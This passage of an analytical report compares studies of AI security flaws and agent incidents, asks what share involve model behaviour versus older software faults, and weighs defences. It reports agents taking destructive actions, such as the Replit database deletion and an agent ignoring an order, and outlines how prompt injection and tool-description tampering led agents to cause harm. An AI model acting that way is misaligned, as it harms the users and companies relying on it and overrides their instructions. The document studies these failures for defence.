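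Dropping the unknown cases assumes they resemble the rest, so publishing a range is safer. If 30 of 100 records are AI-specific, 50 are not and 20 are unknown, the share is between 30% and 50%. Kumar and colleagues do something similar with records where it is debatable whether the agent itself acted. Of the records they coded as the agent acting, 33% involved actual harm, but that share could be from 27% to 42% depending on how they assigned the debatable records.

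## What proportions the studies found, and why they differ

Ma and colleagues found that 41 of the 116 LLM-related vulnerabilities they studied (35.3%) needed a model to act. Adversa AI's *Top AI Security Incidents* (2025) gives the same percentage for the share of documented AI incidents that involved prompt injection, but the match is a coincidence. Ma and colleagues counted flaws in open-source software, whether or not an attacker had ever used them, while Adversa AI counted events such as unauthorised cryptocurrency transfers and fake sales agreements.

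Adversa AI also counted very few cases. It advertises lessons from 16, but no whole number out of 16 gives 35.3%. Six out of 17 does, and 12 out of 17 gives 70.6%, which is its figure for generative AI. Classifying one case differently would change the 35.3% by about six percentage points. If the 17 cases were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 17% to 59%. But Adversa AI chose them, and because it sells security for AI systems, it has a reason to prefer cases that ordinary security products would have missed.

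### Sorting 128,000 CVE records

The largest count comes from Maugeri and three co-authors, who sorted about 128,000 CVE records from 2021 to 2025 into three groups. They used language-model agents in an "actor-critic" arrangement, in which one agent proposes a label and another criticises it. The system then matched the records in the "Adversarial AI" group to a list of attacks on machine learning from NIST, the US standards agency.

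| Group | Share of all records | Approximate number | Share of AI-relevant records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-AI | 98.43% | 126,000 | – |
| AI Supply Chain | 1.05% | 1,340 | 67% |
| Adversarial AI | 0.52% | 670 | 33% |

The supply chain group contains traditional vulnerabilities in the software used to build and run AI. The adversarial AI group is the closest match to AI-specific failure, though it leaves out accidents. So AI-specific flaws make up about one in 200 of all CVE records, or one in three of those that concern AI.

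Both shares could be too low. Maugeri recommends that future studies use more advanced models and also draw on full advisories and linked sources, which suggests the agents worked mostly from the short descriptions in the CVE list. If a description mentions only a code injection in an AI library, an agent will probably file it under supply chain, even if the attack went through a model. False positives would raise the shares.

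The study's records probably end in spring 2025. *An Analysis of Real-World Vulnerabilities and Root Causes* (Moia, Meneses and Sanz) gives quarterly totals that add up to about 114,000 CVE records for 2021 to 2024. The CVE programme added roughly 4,000 a month in 2025, so a complete collection would have reached 128,000 around April. That fits the July 3 deadline for papers on the website of the conference, the *18th ACM Workshop on Artificial Intelligence and Security* (AISec 2025). If so, the study covers very little of the period in which agents became common. Maugeri and co-authors found more records with adversarial implications from 2024 onwards, so a repeat today might well find a higher share.

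### Four flaws or 121 in the same year

Moia and colleagues used the product criterion. From the 182 open-source projects then listed on Huntr, they kept 93 that were popular and relevant to LLMs, and collected all 719 fully analysed CVE records for them from 2019 to 2024. The most common weaknesses were improper input validation (66 cases), division by zero (59) and the use of an invalid memory reference (58). None of these is new, but the researchers did not check whether an attack needed a model, so their results don't show how many of the 719 are AI-specific failures.

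Their quarterly figures include 121 records for 2024. Fluency Security's *State of AI Vulnerability 2025* (2025), a security company's blog post, gives four for the same year and 13 for 2025 up to the time it was written. Both counts come from public CVE data. Fluency Security says its search covered AI frameworks and their implementations but not secondary tools, such as website plugins with AI features. Four is much too low for a search of that scope, since the 93 libraries include well-known frameworks such as TensorFlow and LangChain. All four records involve prompt injection, so the company may in effect have counted only prompt injection vulnerabilities.

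The direction of a trend can depend on whether a study uses counts or shares of all records. Moia and colleagues tested their quarterly counts and found an upward trend (p = 0.026). But the yearly totals were 15 in 2019, 48 in 2020, 213 in 2021, and then lower every year until 2024, so the upward trend comes from the small numbers at the start. As a share of all CVE records, the LLM-related libraries fell from about 1.1% in 2021 to 0.3% in 2024. Some of that fall may be artificial, because the study left out records still awaiting analysis, which are mostly recent.

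A recorded flaw also may not have been exploited. Expel's *The AI CVE exploitation evidence story* reports "exploit evidence" for 4.2% of more than 1,250 CVEs in products from 50 AI vendors. That evidence includes real attacks, but also published demonstrations and high scores from a system that forecasts exploitation. One of the listed flaws, in LangChain's math chain, had no known exploitation according to the US government's entry.

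The 4.2% may also partly reflect the article's layout. Expel discusses ten products in detail, and for nine of them it gives exactly three CVEs with exploit evidence, the same number of "top" flaws it describes for each. Across all ten, 33 of 770 CVEs have such evidence, or 4.3%. If Expel stopped at three per product, the true share with such evidence could be higher, although the share with actual attacks could still be lower. Expel also has a commercial interest in a small percentage, because it sells security monitoring and offers to pick out the few flaws worth fixing, just as Adversa AI has an interest in an alarming one.

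### Choosing the denominator

Ma and colleagues collected all 2,888 recorded flaws in the components on Huntr's list and kept the 116 that were related to LLMs. The 41 flaws that needed a model are 35% of the 116 but only 1.4% of the 2,888. The 35% is the relevant figure for someone who maintains an LLM application and wants to know what kinds of flaw to expect.

The smaller percentage depends on which projects Huntr listed. If Huntr had listed another ten general machine-learning frameworks with a thousand old memory errors between them, the percentage would have fallen from 1.4% to about 1%. If it had listed only tools for building agents, the collection would have excluded most of the 2,772 unrelated vulnerabilities. The 11 of 1,229 in the earlier dataset also came from a very broad collection.

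The 35% is less sensitive to the choice of components, but it depends on which flaws the annotators counted as "LLM-related". If they had also included 100 flaws in general frameworks that people use to run LLMs, none of which needed a model, the share would have dropped to 19%. Comparing two such percentages therefore requires checking how each study decided whether a flaw was related to AI. Papers tend to describe this decision in less detail than their main criterion.

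### Counting types or cases

Alhajjar, Romanosky and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Identifying and Characterizing AI Vulnerabilities*, identified 31 classes of vulnerability in generative AI and considered most of them fundamentally different from traditional software flaws. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* found no new weakness class in 295 advisories. These results are compatible because the first study catalogued types of vulnerability, while the second examined individual cases.

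An invented example shows how both can be right. Suppose a group of products has 100 known flaws. Ninety belong to five old types, such as path traversal and SQL injection, and the other ten each belong to a different new type. Two-thirds of the types are then new, but only a tenth of the flaws are.

The proportions in a catalogue of types also depend on where its compilers looked and how finely they divided what they found. Alhajjar and colleagues worked through the parts of a generative AI system, from the training data to the interface, so weaknesses of the model were bound to dominate. MITRE's selection of weaknesses for AI products includes faults in the ordinary code around the model, and classes only four of its seventeen entries as specific to AI. If MITRE split prompt injection into ten entries, the AI-specific proportion would rise. Neither catalogue estimates how often each type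 occurs.

### From 32 incidents to 487 records

Studies of incidents started later and had much less material. In *When Your AI Becomes a Target*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024) combined earlier reports with newly collected ones, for a total of 32 AI security incidents. They wrote that published accounts left out crucial information about the company and its AI application, so it was often impossible to learn how to prevent a repeat. Many of the incidents came from neglecting established security and privacy practices. They thought access control might help even against direct attacks on AI.

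That result resembles what later studies found about vulnerabilities, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because Grosse and colleagues report "many" of 32 rather than a proportion, and their collection predates the widespread use of agents. Their work is best treated as an early sign that ordinary neglect played a part in attacks on AI systems, at a time when most academic research concerned attacks on models.

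By September 2026 the Agent Incident Registry had 487 records. Kumar and colleagues searched 17 kinds of source, including security advisories, press reports and court records, and found 602 candidates, of which 115 were duplicates. They excluded another 52 leads because they could not open a supporting source. The registry is narrower than most incident databases because it leaves out deepfakes, bias audits, and jailbreaks that produce only text without a concrete security or safety failure.

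Each record has one label for how the event became public, which Kumar and colleagues call its disclosure class, and another for whether a real party suffered harm.

| How the event became public | Records | With real harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in the wild | 110 | 92 |
| Safety failure with no attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Responsible disclosure of a vulnerability | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |
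| Total | 487 | 184 |

Harm occurred in 179 of the 202 attacks and accidents (89%), but in only 5 of the 285 disclosures and demonstrations (less than 2%). In those five, the research affected real people or companies. In one, code under an attacker's control ran on the computers of 16 users who had not consented. EchoLeak is among the records without harm.

A separate label gives the AI's causal role. In 380 records an agent acted, and 124 of these (33%) involved harm. The AI was the target in 69 records, and 29 of these (42%) involved harm. In 36 records a person acted on what the AI had produced, and 31 of these (86%) involved harm, probably because such cases become known only after something has gone wrong. In the last two records, someone only got the system to give a certain response, and nobody was harmed.

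None of these roles is the same as an AI-specific failure. The Replit deletion counts as "agent acted" whether the main cause was the agent ignoring an order or the shared database. An attack on an AI system may exploit the model's behaviour or a missing password check. The registry can show what AI systems were doing during an incident, but someone would have to apply the necessity test to each record to find out what the harm depended on.

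### Why 38% is not a risk

Of the 487 records, 184 (38%) involve real harm. This share depends mostly on how many researchers' findings the registry includes, so it doesn't measure how often an agent's security problem harms someone. If researchers published another 285 disclosures and demonstrations like the existing ones, the share would fall to 24% without any agent becoming safer. If the registry had excluded research altogether, the share would be 89%.

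Estimating risk also requires a measure of exposure, such as the number of tasks that agents completed. The registry has no such measure, because nobody reports a task that went well. Counting records is also a poor way to measure damage, since an attack campaign with thousands of victims and the loss of a single database each get one record.

The same problem affects comparisons within the registry. Kumar and colleagues focus on 336 records in which a generative AI system acted. This excludes, among others, 44 records of physical machines that ran on other kinds of AI, 43 of which involved harm. Of the 336, harm occurred in 8% of records for simple assistants and 54% for fully autonomous systems. This gap at least partly reflects the mix of records, since 76 of the 83 records for assistants are disclosures or demonstrations, compared with 26 of the 59 for autonomous systems. Among attacks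 and accidents alone, harm occurred in 6 of 7 records for assistants and 30 of 33 for autonomous systems, but seven records are too few to support any conclusion about autonomy.

One prolific researcher can also change the proportions. Embrace the Red, an independent research site, supplied 75 of the 336 records, and none of them involved harm. Excluding that site raises the share of records involving harm from 24% to 31%, and excluding the ten largest sources raises it to 40%.

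Kumar and colleagues disclose that their employer sells agent-security products, and that this is a conflict of interest for both the collection and the coding. One of the paper's conclusions is that agents fail in ways that existing tests miss, and a company that sells tests for agents benefits if that appears to be true. However, readers can check the labels against the quoted sources, which puts them in a much better position than readers of Adversa AI's percentages.

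### Attacks on AI as a share of AI news

An October 2026 article on @IT, a Japanese technology site, uses a far broader collection, the OECD's monitor, which held about 9,900 entries for the two years from August 2024 to August 2026. The article classifies about 240 of them, or roughly 2%, as attacks in which AI was the target. Only some of those 240 involved confirmed harm, and most of the confirmed cases fell in the second year.

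The 2% figure is mostly a result of its broad denominator. The monitor also covers discrimination, malfunctions and violations of rights, so the figure is the share of attacks on AI among nearly all the AI problems that the press reports. More coverage of faulty detection systems in schools would lower the share even if the number of attacks on AI stayed the same. The figure also depends on one person's reading of news reports, because the monitor has no category for attacks on AI.

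@IT's description of the attacks is more useful than the percentage. According to the article, attackers targeted the AI's inputs and what it was able to do, rather than the inside of the model, using known methods such as abusing permissions, compromising suppliers' software and demanding ransoms. This supports the view that old methods are common in attacks on AI, but it doesn't show that the attacks would have worked without the model. An attacker who abuses an agent's permissions may well do so by misleading its model.

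### Which figures can go side by side

The table shows the main counts. "Criterion" is whatever a case had to meet to count towards the result.

| Study | Unit | Period | Criterion | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maugeri | CVE record | 2021–2025 | Adversarial AI | 0.52% of about 128,000, or 33% of the AI-relevant records |
| Moia and colleagues | CVE record | 2019–2024 | Flaw in an LLM-related library | 719 |
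| Fluency Security | CVE record | 2024 and part of 2025 | Flaw in an AI framework | 4, then 13 |
| Expel | CVE record | Up to 2026 | Exploit evidence | 4.2% of over 1,250 in AI products |
| Ma and colleagues | Vulnerability | 2023–2025 | Exploit needs an LLM to act | 41, or 1.4% of 2,888 and 35% of 116 |
| *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* | GitHub advisory | January 2025–January 2026 | New CWE class; OWASP risk | No new class in 295; 18 prompt injection and 20 excessive agency in 100 |
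| Alhajjar and colleagues | Class of vulnerability | Published July 2026 | Fundamentally unlike traditional flaws | Most of 31 |
| Grosse and colleagues | Incident | Published March 2024 | AI security incident | 32 |
| Adversa AI | Incident | 2023–2025 | Prompt injection | 35.3%, apparently 6 of 17 |
| @IT | OECD monitor entry | August 2024–August 2026 | AI was the target | About 240 of 9,900 |
| Kumar and colleagues | Registry record | 2022–September 2026 | Real harm | 184 of 487 |
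| Wang and colleagues | Harmful agent incident | January 2025–October 2026 | No attacker | 62 of 72 |

Comparisons within a single study are the most reliable, because the same people applied the same rules to both groups. For example, we can reasonably say that Maugeri's system found twice as many supply-chain flaws as adversarial ones, or that harm is much more common among the registry's accidents than among its demonstrations.

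Comparing studies makes sense if their units, criteria and denominators are similar, and three of the studies come close. Among records that concern AI, Maugeri's system classed 33% as adversarial, and Ma and colleagues found that 35% needed a model to act. In the GitHub study, 29 of 100 advisories carried at least one of the three OWASP labels in which a model's behaviour is most clearly part of the problem. With a sample of that size, the true figure could easily be anywhere from 21% to 39%. Roughly a third of the flaws in public vulnerability records for AI software therefore seem to involve a model's behaviour, and the rest are older software faults.

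The agreement is encouraging because the methods differed. One study used language models to sort short records, another had five researchers trace exploits, and the third used OWASP's list of risks. But the studies are not independent, because they draw on overlapping databases. Most jailbreaks have no public record, which lowers the share of AI-specific failures in all three. The criteria also differ in borderline cases, since poisoned data may count as adversarial AI even when no LLM acts in an exploit.

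The two studies of harm done by agents differ on how often no attacker was involved. Wang and colleagues found no attacker in 62 of 72 harmful incidents (86%). Of the registry's 336 records of generative systems that acted, 81 involved harm, and 34 of those (42%) were safety failures with no attacker. Selection probably explains much of the gap. Wang and colleagues put reports on attack campaigns in a separate group and kept only incidents they could reconstruct, while the registry counts campaigns among attacks in the wild. Accidents are a large part of the known harm from agents on either count, but whether they are the majority depends on how one treats the campaigns.

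Other pairs of figures aren't comparable, even when they look similar. Maugeri's 1.57% for AI-relevant CVE records and @IT's 2% for attacks on AI are both small because each is a share of a very broad collection. The difference between Grosse and colleagues' 32 incidents and the registry's 487 records can't be used as a growth rate, because most of the registry's records describe research findings rather than harm.

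A third of recorded flaws involve a model's behaviour, but the table does not show that a third of the harm does, because one flaw may lead to hundreds of incidents or to none. None of the incident studies reports how many harmful events needed a model's behaviour, how many needed an older fault and how many needed both. The registry's 184 harmful records would be a good set to classify this way first.

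## What the proportions imply for defensive effort

About two-thirds of the recorded flaws in AI software are older software faults, so it may seem obvious that most of a security budget should go to preventing them. Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. Most reports concern older faults.
2. Reports track incidents, so most incidents involve older faults.
3. Incidents track losses, so older faults cause most of the losses.
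4. Losses track the return on further spending, so the next part of the budget will prevent the most harm if it goes to older faults.

The conclusion is probably right for many companies, but the proportions are not what makes it right.

### From reports to losses

Most reports in vulnerability records concern older faults. Three studies with different methods found similar proportions, and developers' discussions fit this pattern. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2025) classified 945 of the security issues that developers had reported in AI projects as ordinary system and software problems. These included 229 about code execution flaws such as path traversal, and 182 about deployment, where insecure settings were the most common problem.

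The claim is an extrapolation for harmful incidents, because none of the incident studies applied the necessity test. Some reports also involve both AI-specific failures and older software faults.

The best reason to think that reports track incidents is that attackers do use familiar weaknesses. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) examined recent attacks in which criminals used AI agents as tools, and found that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel". The agency's annual figures, summarised in IT Pro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*, show that 88% of incidents at large organisations began with phishing, misuse of a valid account, or an attack on a public-facing application or remote service.

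These figures cover every kind of computer system, so they are weak evidence of how AI products fail. The four routes also classify attacks by where the attacker got in, so a company might file an attack on its public chatbot under "public-facing application" whether or not the attack needed the model.

For AI products, the link between reports and incidents is weaker. Most jailbreaks get no public record, and many vendors make reporting difficult. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, found that 36% of 264 vendors had no channel for reporting a flaw and that only 18% explicitly mentioned AI-related risks. (This appears to be an earlier version of the study of disclosure policies discussed above.)

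If AI-specific failures and older software faults cost about the same on average, each kind's share of incidents would roughly match its share of losses. Equal average cost is a reasonable starting assumption, since nobody has shown that AI-specific incidents cost more, and older faults can be ruinous too. But a few incidents can cause most of the damage. The NCSC received 1,831 reports in the year to August 2026 and considered 80 of them, or about 4%, nationally significant. A count of all reports would not show whether AI-specific failures were unusually common or rare among those 80.

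Past losses also omit disasters that have not happened yet. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, one respondent expected frequent substantial incidents from security flaws in AI systems and considered a catastrophe unlikely but plausible. For example, a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of losing 100,000 units would add 100 units to the expected annual loss, even though most years would record no such loss.

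There is also a good argument for the last premise, that further spending brings a higher return where losses are larger. If companies keep losing money to faults with well-known remedies, they have probably not applied those remedies, and doing so should cost little relative to the harm it prevents. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, blames years of technical debt (repairs and upgrades that organisations have put off) and a failure to adopt even basic protections. NCSC's *Cyber chief* attributes the exposure to "tech on the cheap", and *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that operators of critical infrastructure need to invest a great deal more.

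However, this argument holds only if the remedies are not already in place. A company that has already applied them may still lose a lot to older faults because it is large or often targeted, and spending more on the same remedies may barely reduce those losses.

### One budget, two companies

In an invented example, two companies each suffer 100 incidents a year. At each company, 90 incidents involve older faults and cause a loss of 1 unit each, while 10 are AI-specific and cause a loss of 3 units each. Each company has one budget, which it can spend on preventing either kind.

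The first company lacks basic controls, such as installing updates promptly and requiring a login on every administrative page. The second company has these controls and has as many incidents only because it is much larger.

| | Older faults | AI-specific failures |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 90 | 10 |
| Total loss | 90 | 30 |
| Saving if basic controls are absent | 40% of 90 = 36 | 20% of 30 = 6 |
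| Saving if basic controls are in place | 5% of 90 = 4.5 | 20% of 30 = 6 |

The first company should spend the budget on older faults and the second on AI-specific failures, even though the proportions are the same at both. The saving is the number of incidents times the cost of each times the share the budget would prevent. A survey of incidents provides at most the number of incidents. With these costs, spending on older faults saves more if the budget would prevent more than 6.7% of them, because 6.7% of 90 is 6.

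Some controls reduce both kinds of loss. If the same budget could buy a control that prevented 15% of each, that control would save 18 units in total, 13.5 on older faults and 4.5 on AI-specific failures. That is half of what basic controls would save at the first company, but three times the saving from the next best choice at the second.

The first company's best choice also changes after it has spent its budget. Older faults now cause 54 incidents, still 84% of its total. But with basic controls in place, spending another budget on older faults would prevent only 5% of those incidents, saving 2.7 units. The same budget would save 6 units if spent on AI-specific failures and 12.6 if spent on the shared control.

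The example treats the two kinds of incident as separate, which understates the value of some repairs. Some attacks need both a model's behaviour and an older fault. Fixing either the behaviour or the fault prevents the whole loss, so companies should work out which is cheaper to fix before they divide the budget between the categories.

### Are AI-specific flaws harder to fix?

The percentages in the example are invented, and no survey of incidents can supply real ones. Studies of repair offer some evidence about whether effort achieves more against AI-specific flaws or older ones. Alhajjar and colleagues, at the research organisation RAND, conclude that many of the flaws in their 31 classes of AI vulnerability can be only partly patched, because they arise from the data and from what training rewards. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, had earlier found that patches for machine-learning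 flaws often fix only part of the problem and are very expensive or greatly reduce performance.

When a flaw is hard to patch, the return on patching falls, but the return on measures that limit the damage can rise, so the difficulty of patching doesn't settle how much to spend on the flaw. Alhajjar and colleagues recommend treating some of these flaws as permanent risks and managing them with safeguards in the system's design, limits on its operation, and monitoring.

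They would put security controls on the data first. They consider training data the greatest overall risk because poisoned examples can leave a weakness that persists in every product built on the model. This ranking reflects their judgment of the danger, not the number of cases. A company that rents a model can't do much about the model's training data, but it can control which documents its search system retrieves and gives to the model, which they also treat as a priority.

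Ma and colleagues tested automated repair on the 116 LLM-related flaws in their collection, using 20 combinations of repair tool and language model. Some of the tools could handle only flaws in Python programs. A repair counted as a success only if the software still built, resisted every test attack and kept its normal functions.

On average, the tools fixed 25.8% of the flaws that needed a model to act, 10.8 percentage points less than for the flaws that did not. The paper also reports a gap of 15.5 points from conventional vulnerabilities, but this comparison is much weaker. It seems to rest on published results for only seven of the 20 combinations, and six of those come from SWE-bench, a test of fixing ordinary bugs, most of them unrelated to security.

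Other differences between the flaws may explain part of the 10.8 points. Ma and colleagues compared the odds of a successful repair, meaning the number of successes per failure. For flaws that needed a model, the odds were 0.58 times those for the other LLM-related flaws, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.35 to 0.96. The result hardly changed when they adjusted for programming language, severity or year separately. When they combined the factors, the ratio rose to as much as 0.78, and they give no interval for that figure. So flaws that need a model seem harder to repair, but how much harder is unclear.

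The developers' own patches were also larger for flaws that needed a model, with a median of 43 changed lines compared with 14 for flaws that did not, though they usually changed a single file. The automated tools' cost per successful repair did not differ consistently between the two kinds of flaw.

A failed repair in LlamaIndex shows why these flaws are difficult to fix. An attacker could get the model to write a database query that created files on the server. A repair tool blocked queries containing dangerous words, but this also blocked harmless queries that included a name such as "attach". The human developers had configured the database to block the dangerous operation itself, however the query was written. Across all the repair tools, the most common failure was a patch that kept the software working but still let some version of the attack through.

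These results cover automated tools, whose success rates have probably improved with newer models. The tests replayed fixed examples of malicious model output, so they measured repairs to the surrounding code, not to any model. Developers had already fixed all 116 flaws, so these, unlike many of RAND's, were flaws that ordinary engineering could remove, though with more work.

### Controls for accidents and attacks

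Most of the harmful agent incidents that Wang and colleagues collected had no attacker. A defence against prompt injection looks for planted instructions, so it can't help when an agent deletes the wrong folder while doing what its user asked. ROGUE-AI therefore also tested defences taken from incident reports and vendors' fixes.

They tried to defeat some of these by adapting the same situation so that the harmful action took a different form. The table adds up the sessions of all five models.

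| Defence | Harmful sessions | Harmful sessions in adapted versions |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions or labels for the model | 26 of 198 (13%) | 6 of 15 (40%) |
| Checks on tools, such as restricted credentials and spending caps | 26 of 730 (4%) | 98 of 352 (28%) |
| Confirmation by a simulated user | 0 of 135 | Not tested |
| Data-flow tracking | 0 of 141 | 3 of 62 (5%) |

Data-flow tracking records where information came from and uses that record to decide what the agent may do with it. It was the most convincing defence overall, stopping all the harm from the original attacks and nearly all of it from the adapted ones. Many tool checks failed against adapted attacks because they looked at the form of an action. For example, one check searched outgoing messages for account balances but did not look inside an attached file.

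Confirmation also stopped all the harm, but the simulated user was unrealistically careful and approved only actions requested in the task. A real employee who sees thirty requests a day may approve them all. Confirmation can also stop useful work. GPT-5.6-luna finished 7 of 27 tasks with confirmation, compared with 94 of 234 without any defence. The other four models finished a larger share of their tasks with confirmation than without any defence, probably because the tasks differed. Each defence was also relevant to only some of the replications, so the rows of the table aren't directly comparable.

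Some simple checks worked very well. In one replication, an outsider changed the description of a tool after the user had approved it. The agent caused harm in 15 of 16 sessions when the approval was tied to the tool's name, but in none of 16 when it was tied to a fingerprint of the description, which changes if anyone edits the text. Fingerprinting is an old technique for detecting tampering, and it doesn't rely on the model to detect the change.

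Warnings were less reliable. For each model, the researchers took 7 to 11 replications in which it had usually caused harm, and added a note naming the hazard and its consequence after every tool output. Without the note, the harm rate was between 85% and 98%. With it, Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused harm in 1 of 40 sessions, but the other models caused harm in up to 62% of theirs. Stating the hazard without the consequence left the rate at 58% to 82%, and repeating the user's rule left it at 67% to 80%.

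A warning of this kind requires somebody to know about the hazard in advance. A company that knows its tests delete live records would do better to change the tests. Warnings make more sense for hazards that a company can't remove, such as a command that it occasionally needs but that destroys data when someone runs it in the wrong place.

The closest real equivalent to the invented example's shared control is probably a strict limit on what an agent can access. Such a limit works against both accidents and attacks. Wang and colleagues recommend keeping live credentials away from agents, and according to Infosecurity Magazine, OWASP advises in its official list restricting what the model may do and where its output may go. No one has measured what share of losses such limits prevent.

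### First in the vote, twelfth in the records

OWASP's ranking is one of the few attempts to combine incident counts with expert judgment, and the two differ sharply on prompt injection. In the analysis by Lambros and Wilson, practitioners ranked it first of 20 candidate risks, while it ranked twelfth in the incident data, which are compatible with any position from fourth to eighteenth. Misinformation shows the opposite pattern, ranking second in the data and thirteenth in the vote.

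Agreement between the two rankings was weak across all the risks that could be compared. Cohen's kappa was 0.20, with a 90% interval from −0.16 to 0.57, so the rankings may agree no more than they would by chance.

Neither ranking is strong evidence. About 29 people voted, and recent news or the previous year's list may have influenced them. Although Lambros and Wilson call their records incidents, 6,297 of the 6,639 (95%) come from vulnerability databases. The data ranking therefore mostly reflects which flaws people record, and hardly reflects which ones attackers use or how much damage they cause.

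Lambros and Wilson put the two signals on a common scale and give the vote a weight of 0.75 and the data 0.25. If a risk scored 2 in the vote and −0.5 in the data, for example, its combined score would be 0.75 × 2 − 0.25 × 0.5 = 1.375. They favour the vote because the list is meant to express a consensus of practitioners and because the data miss some risks more than others. The project's leaders also told ReversingLabs that one noisy year of incident data could wrongly override practitioners' collective judgment. Even with a weight of 0.25, the data can move a risk up or down noticeably when the two signals differ widely.

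These are sensible reasons to keep the data from dominating, but they don't show that 0.75 is better than 0.6 or 0.9. Under the chosen weights, prompt injection has a 99% probability of being among the top three risks. That figure mostly reflects the weight on a vote that had already put it first. Lambros and Wilson also call the expert ranking robust because they found no reason to change it when they used four other classifiers. But the choice of classifier affects only the incident counts, so this test can't show whether the practitioners were right.

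Experts worry a lot about prompt injection despite the few recorded incidents. OWASP's explanation is that existing defences work, and ROGUE-AI gives this some support. Twelve of its replications rebuild known prompt-injection attacks on real products, and the five main models caused harm in only 2 of 180 sessions. The planted text reached the model in 108 of the 166 sessions with a log, so the models often resisted it. When the researchers reran eight of the attacks after restoring missing product details, five succeeded against the older GPT-4.1-mini and between none and four against each of the main models.

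These were published attacks, though, and a determined attacker would try new ones. Wang and colleagues cite research in which adaptive attacks got past 12 recent defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks.

Scarce reporting must also be part of the explanation, although nobody knows how many attacks are missing from the records.

Or the risk may be low, because attackers have easier methods. There is a precedent in military AI. *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, 2022) examined attacks meant to hide objects from US defence systems. It found many of the attacks infeasible in practice, because they required too much knowledge or an unrealistic way of reaching the target, although the academic literature had suggested that most of these systems were in constant peril. The comparison with prompt injection is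 imperfect, since anyone can send an email with a hidden instruction.

Each explanation would justify a different budget. If defences are holding the attacks back, cutting the defences would let the attacks return. If reports are missing, companies should first spend money on detection. If the risk is low, they can safely spend less. Companies could find out which applies to them by recording attempted injections as well as successful ones. Many blocked attempts would suggest that the defences matter, and very few attempts would suggest low risk, provided the company can detect them. The evidence favours a mixture of effective defences and missing reports, but it can't rule out low risk.

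### Who should spend on what

A company that runs AI applications should first check whether it has basic security controls, because that matters more than any published proportion. If outsiders can reach its database without a password, as they could with McKinsey's Lilli, closing that gap is almost certainly the best use of its next budget. The early finding that many AI security incidents came from neglecting established practices suggests that quite a few companies lack these controls.

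Once the basics are in place, the company should limit what its agents can read, change and send, and require confirmation for the few irreversible actions. Filters for planted instructions are worth adding where an agent must both read text from strangers and handle private data. They should come after the limits, because they do nothing about accidents.

Unlike its customers, a model developer can change the learned behaviour itself, and an improvement benefits every application built on the model. No single customer's losses reflect the full value of that work, so customers' budgets are a poor guide to how much the developer should do. There is also clear room for improvement, since the Gemini and DeepSeek models in ROGUE-AI often took the harmful step even when a warning came directly before it.

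Developers should train and test models on ordinary hazards as well as on attacks. Rerunning the ROGUE-AI replications on a new model costs between $0.54 and $47, which is trivial for a company that trains models. Developers must also protect their own weights and training data from theft, so they can't leave older software faults to their customers.

Research funders should look for work that companies won't pay for. Remedies for older faults already exist, and the open question is why people don't use them. AI-specific failures mainly need better remedies. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) finds more work on attacks than on defences in several areas, including language models and speech recognition, and few usable protections. Another paper showing that a model can be fooled is therefore probably worth less than a defence that survives adaptive attacks.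 Funders could also pay for missing measurements, such as how much harm a given control prevents at companies with and without basic security.

Regulators can collect information that companies have no reason to publish. *Position* (2024), a paper on disclosure and AI security, points out that the EU's AI Act explicitly requires reports of AI incidents only according to their harm and impact. This captures accidents but would miss a serious flaw found before it did damage. Regulators could ask for reports of such flaws too, and require every vendor to have a channel for receiving them. Incident reports should state which basic controls were in place and roughly how many tasks the system had performed, so that analysts can estimate rates.

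The law should not fix the share of spending for each kind of problem, because the best share differs between companies and changes as they improve. Minimum standards for basic controls are easier to justify. It is harder to decide who should be responsible for the rest. One respondent in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* objects to the consensus that model developers are primarily responsible for security vulnerabilities, arguing that the vulnerability is in the whole AI system and not in the model. Responsibility should probably fall on whoever can fix the problem: the model developer for a model's tendency to obey planted text, the maker of a coding service for a database shared between testing and live use, and the customer for the passwords it gives an agent.
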